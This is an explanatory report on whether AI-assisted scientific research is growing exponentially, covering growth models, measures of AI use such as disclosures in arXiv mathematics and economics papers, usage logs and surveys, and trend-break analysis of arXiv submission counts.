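# Is AI-assisted research growing exponentially, and how can the growth be measured before it reaches everyday life?

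## What does the claim say, and what exactly is supposed to be growing?

AI-assisted research is research in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system does part of the work, from editing a paper to finding a proof. It includes AI-led research, in which the system does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, traces the practice from programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as BACON, which searched data for simple numerical laws, to the specialised machine-learning systems that spread through the sciences from the 1990s. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers in every discipline could use a general-purpose system instead of building one for each problem. By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were publishing discoveries themselves. According to *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, an Economist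 article reprinted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous questions in mathematics, and then released solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day.

Some people generalize from results like these to science as a whole. The strong form of the claim is that AI is making research output double at short, steady intervals, and that the effect is not yet visible in daily life. The weak form is only that some fields are speeding up. Evidence for the weak form does little to support the strong one, because a field can jump ahead once and then continue at its old growth rate.

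### Who makes the claim

Some of the wording closest to the strong form of the claim comes from a two-year-old essay in which Google DeepMind (2024) urged governments to help bring about a "new golden age" of AI-enabled science. Lifeboat Foundation's *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) reproduces the opening, where DeepMind wrote that scientists' use of AI was growing exponentially and that society would soon feel the benefits more directly. The opening contains both halves of the claim, but the exponential growth is in use. It then reports that one in three postdoctoral researchers used language models for literature reviews, coding and editing, but a figure for a single date isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

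Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closer to this claim in September 2026. Announcing an enzyme system that the company's model Claude had found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, he wrote that AI for biology was on "a similar exponential trend", as The Tribune's *Anthropics Claude makes biomedical breakthrough discovers novel enzyme system* reported. He was comparing it to AI performance, which he had just described as going from weak to superhuman within a few years in one intellectual domain after another. He was describing how good AI gets at biology, not how much biology gets done. The Hindustan Times article shortened this to a promise that AI-powered biology is on an "exponential trend", which reads like a forecast about research.

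Amodei has used "exponential" elsewhere, again about the technology itself. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) describes the pace of AI development as a warning sign that calls for safeguards. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been most surprised by "the lack of public recognition" of how close the end of that exponential was.

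OpenAI's executives have been bolder about science but have not given a rate. Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for AI and science, said in February 2026 that if AI could do the next 25 years of science in five, the world of 2030 would have the science of 2050. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, called this an extraordinary claim, and much of it depends on the "if". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in December that AI progress had accelerated sharply during the year and that he expected the same of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that the pace of "science as a whole" would speed up in the coming years (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He was more careful about 2026 itself, speaking of "first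 signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier.

All four men work for companies that sell AI, so their descriptions need supporting numbers. None of them gives a doubling time for research output in these statements.

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, makes a fuller argument from outside the companies. In an October 2026 essay he sees "signs of a speedup in science" and calls the examples so far "very minor, preliminary efforts", which is the weak form, but he expects a golden age that lasts for decades. He argues that the supply of trained people used to limit research, and that adding more of them lowered average ability, by 37% to 53% in an estimate from the economists Ekerdt and Wu. In his view AI agents don't have this limit, because anyone with more chips can run more of them. They also shorten the theoretical part of the cycle between theory and experiment,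 and they can read the whole literature. Smith's example is an OpenAI project in which thousands of agents studied how disrupting particular genes affects cells across the mouse brain. The team estimated that comparable human work, one gene disruption at a time, would take months to a year.

Sceptics mainly reply that AI produces more papers without adding to understanding. *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, a neuroscientist's essay in Persuasion, supports this partly with a *Nature* analysis of 41 million papers. In that analysis, scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers, while the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%.

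There is less disagreement about AI's effect on daily life. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks a "compounding revolution" is under way but still calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* is much more skeptical. It grants that AI has begun to solve mathematics problems that puzzled great minds for years, but observes that most people's use of it has barely changed. This agreement doesn't settle whether large gains are on their way, since we would expect no visible effects yet in either case.

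### Exponential growth, S-curves and acceleration

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. The time it takes to double, d, is then constant as well, and its size at time t is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is the size at the start. Suppose a field produces 100 results a year and its yearly output doubles every two years. It will produce 200 results in year 2, 400 in year 4 and 800 in year 6, a growth rate of about 41% a year.

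An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling K the formula becomes

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

Growth on an S-curve speeds up until the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then slows. Acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises, so the doubling time gets shorter. The table shows the same imaginary field on each path. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10,000 results a year, and on the accelerating path the doubling time drops from two years to one after year 6.

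| Year | Steady exponential | S-curve | Acceleration after year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 198 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 388 | 400 |
| 6 | 800 | 748 | 800 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1,391 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 2,443 | 12,800 |
| 12 | 6,400 | 3,926 | 51,200 |

After six years the S-curve is only 6.5% below the exponential, a gap that normal fluctuations in a real count could hide. The S-curve's inflection point comes a little after year 13. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, the steady exponential is a straight line, the S-curve bends below it and the accelerating path curves upwards.

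In everyday speech, people would say all three columns accelerate, because the yearly additions keep getting bigger. The steady exponential gains 100 results in the first two years and 3,200 in the last two. But it doesn't accelerate in the strict sense, because its growth rate never changes. Much of the confusion about AI and science comes from using "accelerate" in both senses.

Steady doubling needs a mechanism by which growth produces more growth. In Smith's account, scientific advances raise national income, and the extra income pays for more electronic scientists. He says this could be interrupted if only human researchers can do some essential task, or if AI brings diminishing returns. Either would bend the growth towards an S-curve. Clark's forecast is different. He borrows the idea of the singularity from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 imagined intelligent machines creating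 still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales. If research followed this pattern, its doubling time would keep shrinking, so it would grow faster than exponentially.

### Science was growing exponentially before AI

The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially for more than a century, and almost all of that growth came before ChatGPT existed. Fast Company puts the doubling time since 1900 at about 10 to 15 years, and growth since 1980 at 8% to 9% a year, which means a doubling every eight or nine years. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) cites roughly 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, which works out to slower growth of 6.6% a year, or a doubling about every 11 years. Databases cover different journals, so a difference of a percentage point or two between estimates may not mean much.

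Derek de Solla Price, the founder of scientometrics (the statistical study of scientific publishing), did not think this growth could last. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he forecast that shortages of resources and talent would limit research. In effect, he expected science to follow an S-curve and thought growth would soon slow. Many scholars of the time agreed. But paper counts kept doubling about every 10 to 15 years, a pace that multiplies output by 16 to 64 over six decades. Fast Company calls Price's forecast perhaps the most stunningly incorrect in the study of science.

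That verdict is fair for papers but a little hasty for the rest, because Price also expected new discoveries to decline, and nobody can test that by counting papers. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", one of several studies cited at the start of Smith's essay, reported that scientific progress was slowing. Clark told his audience that in most countries research productivity had been falling for half a century while the number of researchers grew rapidly. If these accounts are right, the number of papers grew exponentially during a long decline in what each researcher achieved.

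Science was already growing roughly exponentially, so exponential growth alone is not evidence of an effect of AI. On a logarithmic scale, that growth is a roughly straight line, and an effect of AI would have to make the line steeper. Statisticians look for a trend break, a date at which the growth rate changes by more than its usual variation. A single year of fast growth is at most a hint of a trend break, even a year like 2026, when submissions to the preprint server arXiv through August were 26.8% higher than a year earlier, according to Nee and colleagues.

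Weil's "25 years in five" can be read in two ways. Both describe a huge change, but only the first is exponential. In the first reading, 25 years of growth happen in five. At 6.6% a year, yearly output grows about fivefold in 25 years. To do that in five years, it would have to grow by about 38% a year and double roughly every 2.2 years, one fifth of the old doubling time. That would be the strong claim. In the second reading, AI raises yearly output to five times its present level all at once, and it stays there. The world would also get 25 years' worth of today's research in five years, but output would not grow after the jump.

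### Six quantities that can grow separately

There remains the question of what to put on the vertical axis. The phrase "AI is producing more papers" can refer to at least four different things, as Nee and colleagues point out. They separate the flow of papers, the traces AI leaves in their language, the use that authors disclose, the part AI plays in the scientific work itself and the value of the resulting knowledge, and they warn that these "may move at different rates". Their list covers the middle of a longer ladder, which starts with the technology and ends with the public:

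1. Capability of AI: what the systems can do, for instance on tests or on tasks of a given length.
2. Use by researchers: how many of them work with AI, how often and for what. Someone who has a model polish an abstract and someone who has it build a proof both count as users.
3. Volume of papers: how many manuscripts researchers post or publish.
4. Number of discoveries: new results that people can count one by one, such as solved problems, software flaws or broken speed records.
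5. Value of the knowledge: whether the results are correct, new and robust, whether they explain anything, and whether other researchers build on them.
6. Effect on daily life: medicines, products, prices and incomes that people outside research would notice.

Most of the disagreement over the claim looks smaller once each statement is matched to the quantity it describes. Amodei's exponential is about capability and Google DeepMind's is about use, while the neuroscientist in Persuasion accepts the growth in volume but doubts the value. Other statements don't specify a quantity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) begins its science chapter with the judgement that AI is transforming science at an accelerating rate. That may well be true, but it can't be plotted because "transforming" has no unit.

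Growth at one stage of research does not automatically carry over to the next. A laboratory might propose 50 drug candidates a year and have the staff and equipment to test 20. If AI doubles the proposals to 100, and then to 200 a year later, the laboratory can still test only 20. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) break research into stages and find that AI helps a great deal at some of them, such as design with the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and more subtly at others, such as the choice of questions.

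METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracked seven series of records that programmers and mathematicians keep of their best methods. They include the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the efficiency of training a small language model called nanoGPT and the theoretical cost of multiplying matrices. Language models had contributed to the records in two of the seven, nanoGPT and the image-recognition task CIFAR-10. AI use had therefore grown from nothing, yet none of the seven series clearly changed slope. In the same study, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and of mathematical results did speed up. Seven series is a small sample, and progress on some of them might have slowed without AI, so a steady line could hide a real contribution. Checking this requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened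 without AI, which the records alone do not provide.

The rungs also don't have to move in order. If AI helps the imaginary laboratory choose its 20 candidates better, more of them will become working drugs, and the value of its research will rise even if it runs no more tests and publishes no more papers.

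## How fast is the use of AI in research growing?

Published growth rates for AI use in research range from 26% in a year to tenfold in five months. The rates differ mostly because people count different things as use, and each way of counting misses some users.

### Papers that mention AI and papers that apply it

The simplest way to measure the growth is to count the papers that mention AI. Stanford HAI found about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences for 2025 in Web of Science, a database of journal articles, up from 63,547 in 2024. At that rate, 26% a year, the number would double every three years. AI-related papers made up 6.8% of natural-science output, ranging from 5.8% in the physical sciences to 8.8% in earth science. In 2010 all of these shares were below 1%.

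Counting papers that mention AI can overstate or understate its use in research. The count can include papers that only discuss AI, and it misses undisclosed use, such as a chemist writing her analysis code with a chatbot. It also lags behind actual use, because a paper published in 2025 may report work done a year or two earlier.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) dealt with the first error by separating the use of AI as a research method from mere mention of it. A small language model processed the abstracts of 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024 in the open catalogue OpenAlex. It first copied out the sentences that described the study's methods, then listed those methods and labelled each one as AI or not, so an essay about AI should drop out at the second step. To check the labels, people coded 911 abstracts by hand. About 83% of the papers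 that the model labelled as using AI did use it, and the model found 96% of the papers that the human coders identified as using AI.

By this measure, the use of AI methods began to rise sharply around 2015. In 2024 they appeared in 10.7% of the papers in the physical sciences and engineering that reported any method, compared with 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. Between 2005 and 2024 the share grew at least fourfold in every field but one. Castro-Torres and colleagues describe the recent growth as exponential in almost every field, but exponential growth can be slow, and the minimum they report is 7.3% a year, which is a doubling about every ten years. They also doubt that the growth has transformed much, because the AI-based papers cluster in a few topics close to computer science and rely on conventional statistics.

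Castro-Torres and colleagues' own robustness check gives a reason to discount some of the growth they report. In about 348,000 articles from the journal PLOS ONE, they found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but in only 2.1% of the abstracts. This undercount distorts the growth rate because it changed over time. Between the period up to 2019 and the period from 2020 to 2024, the share rose about fourfold in the abstracts, from 1.1% to 4.6%, but only a little over twofold in the full texts, from 5.6% to 12.4%. The researchers think that authors now report AI methods in more standard ways, which makes them easier to spot in an abstract. Much of the difference in this one journal may therefore come from how people write.

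### Traces in wording

Researchers who use a chatbot to polish a paper rarely mention it in the abstract, but their word choice can reveal it. After the release of ChatGPT, words such as "delve" became much more common in abstracts than earlier trends predicted. The excess-vocabulary method uses this surplus to estimate the minimum share of texts influenced by AI. The Decoder's *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey* reports that a team from Tübingen and Northwestern put the share of AI-influenced abstracts in PubMed, a biomedical database, at 10% or more, and as high as 35% in some countries and disciplines. The team suspected that the real figures were higher, since many authors revise what the AI gives them.

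Mixture models go a step further and estimate the share itself. Suppose a word appears in a fraction h of abstracts by human writers and in a fraction m of abstracts that AI has edited. If a share a of this year's abstracts is AI-edited, the word will appear in a fraction

p = (1 − a) · h + a · m

of them, which gives a = (p − h) / (m − h). With h = 1%, m = 21% and p = 5%, the estimate is 20%. Real models do this with many words at once.

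Both h and m can change over time. If AI companies train newer models to use the word in only 11% of the abstracts they edit, while AI editing doubles to 40% of abstracts, the word will still appear in 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5% of abstracts. Anyone using the old value of m will then report no growth. If instead AI editing stays at 20% but human writers pick up the word from their reading and h rises to 3%, the old formula gives an AI share of 28%. Researchers can recalibrate with text from newer models, but they rarely know which model an author used. Wording can therefore show fairly well whether AI editing is common in a given year, but it is a poor measure of how fast it is growing. It also misses AI work outside the prose, such as code or a proof.

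### What mathematicians disclose

Authors can also state in their papers how they used AI. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 papers submitted to the mathematics sections of arXiv between March 1 and August 20, 2026, and searched the full texts for statements about AI. They count a use as substantive if AI helped to construct a proof, formulate a problem, formalize or verify an argument, or contribute to the mathematics in some other way. They count help with language, code or literature as non-substantive.

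Jin and colleagues converted each PDF to text and had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read it and fill in a fixed questionnaire. For each type of AI use, the model had to answer yes or no, rate its confidence from 1 to 3, and quote the passage it relied on word for word. The model only had to find and understand what the authors had disclosed, which is much easier than judging the mathematics.

The table shows the monthly counts, with their share of that month's submissions in brackets. The last column, for papers that disclose only non-substantive use, comes from subtracting the papers that disclose substantive use from the total.

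| 2026 | Submissions | Any disclosed AI use | Substantive use | Of which proof construction | Non-substantive use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 250 (4.75%) | 73 (1.39%) | 50 (0.95%) | 177 (3.36%) |
| April | 5,097 | 281 (5.51%) | 110 (2.16%) | 74 (1.45%) | 171 (3.35%) |
| May | 5,525 | 430 (7.78%) | 174 (3.15%) | 136 (2.46%) | 256 (4.63%) |
| June | 6,106 | 570 (9.34%) | 253 (4.14%) | 183 (3.00%) | 317 (5.19%) |
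| July | 6,464 | 961 (14.87%) | 470 (7.27%) | 337 (5.21%) | 491 (7.60%) |
| August 1–20 | 4,487 | 1,083 (24.14%) | 632 (14.09%) | 445 (9.92%) | 451 (10.05%) |
| Whole period | 32,944 | 3,575 (10.85%) | 1,712 (5.20%) | 1,225 (3.72%) | 1,863 (5.66%) |

Disclosed AI use of any kind rose fivefold and substantive use rose tenfold, though six data points are too few to tell what kind of curve this is. Among papers that disclosed AI use, the share reporting a substantive use rose from 29% in March to 58% in August.

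Mathematics was the only field in which Castro-Torres and colleagues had found no exponential growth by 2024. They counted the use of AI to collect and analyse data, which pure mathematicians seldom do. A different use of AI spread in 2026, and a classifier built to detect the earlier kind could easily have missed it.

Substantive use of AI varies widely by field. Combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging discrete objects, had by far the most papers with substantive use, with 397 (11.7% of its submissions). Number theory followed with 135 (8.0%), probability with 110 (6.4%) and algebraic geometry with 95 (6.5%). Metric geometry had the highest rate, 13.1%, but from a small sample (40 of 305 papers). Numerical analysis and the analysis of partial differential equations, both large fields, were at about 2%. Problems in combinatorics may suit current models better, or its researchers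 may be quicker to try new tools and to admit it. Jin and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

Many people contributed to this surge. The 1,712 substantive papers have 2,764 authors, and 83.6% of them appear on only one paper, although the most active author appears on 20. Of the authorship that Jin and colleagues could assign to countries, two-thirds is in the United States and China. Use is even more concentrated by supplier. OpenAI's systems appear in 60% of all papers that disclose AI use and Anthropic's in 22%, so a single release from one company can change the whole series.

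The labels have no error rate yet, because more than ten volunteers were still checking a sample by hand when the paper came out. At least one automated measurement also looks wrong. The paper gives an average length of 1.93 pages for texts that average about 106,000 characters, which would fill dozens of pages. A page-counting error doesn't affect the disclosure labels, and a constant error rate in the labels would affect estimates of growth much less than estimates of the level. Still, these problems are a reason to wait for the manual results before relying on any single percentage.

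### Economics has taken longer

Economists started using AI earlier, but their use has grown more slowly. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) searched 24 series of economics working papers, 23 from institutions such as central banks and universities and one from the economics section of arXiv. He recorded whether authors disclosed AI use and whether they thanked a human research assistant.

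| Half-year | Disclosed AI use, all series | arXiv economics | Institutional series | Institutional papers crediting an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 H1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| 2022 H2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.3% |
| 2023 H1 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 27.3% |
| 2023 H2 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 29.5% |
| 2024 H1 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 29.4% |
| 2024 H2 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 30.4% |
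| 2025 H1 | 6.2% | 7.9% | 5.6% | 31.3% |
| 2025 H2 | 7.2% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 29.4% |
| 2026 H1 | 11.4% | 13.2% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| July–October 2026 | 21.1% | 24.6% | 17.3% | 32.2% |

The overall share disclosing AI use rose sixfold from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2026, doubling about every nine months on average. It grew unevenly, hardly moving during 2025 and then nearly tripling by the autumn of 2026. The share among arXiv economists ended at 24.6%, almost the same as among mathematicians in August, even though AI hadn't settled any famous conjectures in economics.

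The two studies classify AI use differently. About four in five of the economics disclosures that Fourie could classify concern what he calls operational use, such as coding, data work or derivations. Jin and colleagues would classify the coding as non-substantive. Both choices make sense, because in mathematics a proof is the result, whereas in empirical economics most of the result comes from the code. But a "substantive" percentage from one field is therefore not comparable with an "operational" one from the other.

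In the institutional series, the share of papers that credit a research assistant in the acknowledgements has stayed between 27% and 32% since 2022. It should be falling if AI were simply taking over assistants' work. Papers that disclose AI use credit 0.55 more named assistants than other papers by the same economist. Fourie argues that easier coding and data work leads researchers to take on bigger studies, which then need more people. Economists who keep careful records may also be the ones who list both their software and their assistants, and acknowledgements don't show how many hours each assistant worked.

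### More use or more candour?

Disclosure figures alone can't show how fast AI use is growing, because the share of papers that disclose AI use is the share that used it multiplied by the fraction of users who disclose it. A tenfold rise in disclosure could mean that use grew tenfold while users disclosed it at the same rate, or that use grew fivefold while users became twice as likely to disclose it. For example, if 30% of mathematicians who used AI substantively disclosed it in March and 60% did in August, actual substantive use rose from about 4.6% to 23.5%.

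Researchers probably became more open about using AI. In June 2026, midway through the period, a group of researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which called for transparency about AI. arXiv also has a policy on authors' use of generative AI. Using AI may also have gained prestige after it helped to settle well-known conjectures, which probably made researchers less embarrassed to credit a model with part of a proof.

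Greater candour alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though. Among mathematicians who used AI substantively, the share who said so would have had to rise tenfold in five months, which means that at least nine in ten kept quiet about it in March. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the substantive share had already tripled by June. The steepest rise came in July and August, along with new models. Jin and colleagues listed the oldest problems that authors reported as resolved, and in that list GPT-5.6 first appears in July's papers and dominates August's. OpenAI also began giving thousands of academics free access to its best models that July, as it announced in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

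If mathematicians had only become more open about using AI, the table should show disclosures of editing and coding help growing about as fast as disclosures of proofs. But the share of papers with non-substantive use grew threefold, while the share with substantive use grew tenfold. Even if greater openness explained all of the threefold growth and applied equally to proofs, substantive use would still have more than tripled in five months. The comparison is imperfect because a mathematician who moves on from editing to proofs also moves from the non-substantive column to the substantive one, and because the new norms may have been aimed mainly at proofs.

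Hidden use, by contrast, leads to undercounting. The ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann sees a huge gap between how much researchers use AI in writing and how often they acknowledge it, as 许 reported in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026). He says most journals allow AI if authors declare it, but few authors do.

Fourie's data give a rough idea of the gap, because he ran a detector of AI-like prose over the economics papers as well as searching them for disclosures. Of 13,713 papers since 2023 with both measurements, 992 disclosed AI use and the detector flagged 1,139, but only 137 papers were in both groups. About a thousand flagged papers, or seven in eight, disclosed nothing, and a reader who relied on disclosure alone would have missed them. Some mismatch was expected, since some of the flags are false alarms and the detector doesn't cover AI-written code.

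So the 14% for mathematics in August is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate. Hidden use distorts the measured growth rate only if the share of use that authors hide changes, and that share could rise or fall. If a backlash made authors more secretive next year, disclosures could level off while use kept growing.

### Usage logs and surveys

AI companies can see use that authors don't disclose. In *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), OpenAI reported that messages to ChatGPT on advanced science and mathematics grew by nearly 50% in 2025, reaching almost 8.4 million a week, sent by about 1.3 million users. At that rate, messages would double in a little under two years, far more slowly than disclosures of AI use in mathematics. The users include students and engineers as well as researchers, and a message can be anything from a question about a definition to an instruction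 that sets an agent working for hours. OpenAI quoted the same figures when it announced its programme for academics in July 2026, so they don't show how use changed in the first half of that year, when disclosure was climbing fastest.

The most detailed look at researchers comes from *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in that programme. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages by research activity, and nobody on the team read them. Reading accounted for 28% of the average scientist's messages and writing for 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026). The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise what the AI had given them.

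Some of the headline figures depend heavily on whether they count scientists or requests. OpenAI reported that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, counting anyone who sent at least three messages on the subject. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), which cites OpenAI's figures for June and July, puts ideas and hypotheses at only 7% of ChatGPT requests. Both figures can be true, since many scientists might ask for ideas occasionally. Usage also differs between products. The same paper cites a study of Google's Gemini in which data analysis and modelling made up 42% of scientific interactions and research communication 14%, whereas writing and communication made up more than 30% on ChatGPT.

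Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the participants. Of these, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI, and that coding would take almost three times as long without it. About 45% said that checking or correcting AI's answers limited the benefit. The participants had signed up for free access to the best models, so they were already keen on AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature*, as relayed by 许, that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

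A Google survey of more than 600 scientists suggests a smaller effect on the working week as a whole (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science: Early Insights*). The scientists reported saving just under seven hours a week, which would make them about 1.2 times as fast in a 40-hour week. The figure of 1.9 covers the tasks people gave to the AI, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

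None of these studies gives a growth rate for researchers, because each describes a single period. Surveys from different years show that use is rising, but their questions and samples differ too much to calculate a doubling time. In the winter of 2023–24, 37% of the researchers in a survey by the publisher Elsevier used AI for work. About a year later, 45% of the first 1,043 respondents to a Wiley survey used it in their research, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*. By September 2026, nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey used it every day.

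Growth in the number of researchers using AI is also limited, because once 45% of them use it, the share can double only once more. Further growth has to come from each researcher handing over more work, which is starting from a low level. In OpenAI's logs for June and July 2026, tasks that would take a person four hours or more made up nearly 7% of requests from the heaviest fifth of users in each field and 3.5% of requests from everyone else.

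## Are researchers producing more papers because of AI?

Researchers posted far more papers in 2026 than earlier growth would predict. AI is probably the main reason, although nobody has measured its share of the increase directly. Most of the evidence comes from arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics, computer science and some related fields, but little of medicine or chemistry. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions doubled in the eight years to 2024, growing 9.6% a year on average, then almost doubled again in two years, growing 40% a year. If the 40% rate lasted, the number of papers would fit the exponential reading of Weil's "25 years in five".

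The number of papers sent to arXiv may be rising even faster than its submission counts show. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page listed 2,980,812 submissions up to March 2026. Adding the 2,431 articles migrated from elsewhere gives exactly the number of articles available on arXiv, so the count seems to leave out papers that moderators rejected. According to the research institute Data & Society, arXiv's rejection rates were low and stable for years but have climbed sharply since 2023.

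### Looking for breaks in the arXiv series

In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, searched for trend breaks without trying to detect AI-written text. He used only the number of papers and the details attached to each one, such as its authors and subject categories. He modelled the monthly count N like this:

ln N(t) = a + b · t + s + w · ln W + c · max(0, t − τ) + error

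Here t is time in years and b is the slope of the line, so growth of 9% a year means b = 0.086. The seasonal term s is a separate adjustment for each calendar month, since researchers submit more papers in some months than in others. W is the number of weekdays in the month. The term with c is zero before a date τ, then bends the line by changing its slope from b to b + c. Contaldi fitted the model to the data from January 2010 onwards and put in two bends by hand, in April 2020 and April 2021, to account for a surge of papers during the pandemic and the correction after it.

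He then tried every month as the possible date of a further bend. An extra bend always improves the fit a little, even in random data, so he needed a rule for deciding whether the improvement was worth having. He used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + p · ln n

Here n is the number of months, p is the number of parameters in the model, and RSS is the sum of the squared differences between the model and the data. A lower BIC is better. The first part falls as the fit improves, and the second part rises with every parameter. With 201 months of data, each new parameter adds 5.3 points, so it must reduce the RSS by at least 2.6% to lower the BIC. Statisticians usually treat a drop of more than 10 points as very strong evidence for the model with the lower BIC.

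Allowing one new bend lowered the BIC by 83 points and removed more than a third of the squared error. Allowing two bends lowered the BIC by another 41 points. Successive months resemble each other, so 201 months contain less information than 201 independent observations. When Contaldi corrected for this, the drops shrank to 52 and 25 points, still far more than chance would easily produce.

From 2010 to late 2022, submissions grew 9.0% a year, in line with about 9% over three decades. The first of the two new bends falls in mid-2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, and submissions grew roughly 16% a year after it. That date is uncertain because it moves to the turn of 2022–23 if the model allows only one new bend. Contaldi also can't separate the bend from the recovery after the pandemic. The second bend falls between December 2025 and February 2026, two to four months after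 AI companies released a cluster of models that could work through long tasks on their own. Its date stays in that range even when he leaves out the record month of September 2026.

Adding another bend anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 worsened the BIC by at least 4 points, so the total shows no separate bend during ChatGPT's first three years.

### Which fields grew

The two breaks come from different fields. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the number of papers with a computer-science listing grew 24% a year, compared with 47% for papers in arXiv's artificial-intelligence category and 8.1% for papers without a computer-science listing. The extra growth in those years came from more research about AI, and Contaldi finds no sign that chatbots were increasing the number of papers in other fields.

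To conclude that there is "no sign" of an AI effect, he compares the 8.1% with the historical growth rate for all of arXiv, including computer science. Computer science was already growing faster than the other fields, so their normal rate was probably below 9%, and the 8.1% could include a small effect of AI.

After November 2025, the number of papers in the other fields began rising quickly. The table shows how far each group rose above its earlier trend and how much it grew over the same months a year earlier. Every group except computer science excludes papers also listed under computer science.

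| arXiv group | Yearly growth, January 2022–November 2025 | Above that trend, December 2025–September 2026 | Growth, January–September 2025 | Growth, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except computer science | 8.1% | 17.1% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 26.5% | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | 10.0% | 26.1% | 15.1% | 38.3% |
| Quantum physics | 12.3% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 33.6% |
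| Economics | 15.9% | 17.2% | 22.5% | 33.9% |
| Condensed matter physics | 5.7% | 12.3% | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Particle physics, theory | 4.6% | 14.5% | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Particle physics, experiment | 1.7% | 14.6% | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| Astrophysics | 7.5% | 8.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | −12.0% | 19.7% | −3.4% |
| Computer science | 24.2% | 5.5% | 23.9% | 33.0% |

Growth stands out in mathematics, where the monthly count of papers was about 15% above the previous year's until February 2026. The count was 32% higher than a year earlier in May, 46% higher in June and July, 79% higher in August and 108% higher in September, when there were 8,203 papers compared with 3,945 a year before. The growth is spread across the discipline. Papers in differential geometry almost tripled and those in number theory increased by a factor of about 2.5, while those in numerical analysis and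 optimization, the most computational branches, increased by a factor of 1.6.

Contaldi suggests that AI adds the most papers where a researcher can finish the work at a desk. Particle physics is a good test because its theorists and experimenters share conferences, funding and publishing habits. Growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% to 21.6%, with a trend break in December 2025. Growth in experimental papers slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%, with no break in 2025 or 2026. But the two groups rose above their own trends by almost the same amount, 14.5% and 14.6%. Contaldi gives the experimental excess little weight because the experimental trend is nearly flat and very noisy. I think the contrast between theory and experiment is suggestive rather than conclusive.

 

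Contaldi also compares the other fields with computer science, where the excess is much smaller, and concludes that the surge of 2026 is separate from the boom in AI research. But computer science is a poor comparison group. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science (Gault 2026, 404 Media), which would have reduced its count just as the other fields surged. Computer science also grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, but its excess looks small because the trend already assumed growth of 24% a year.

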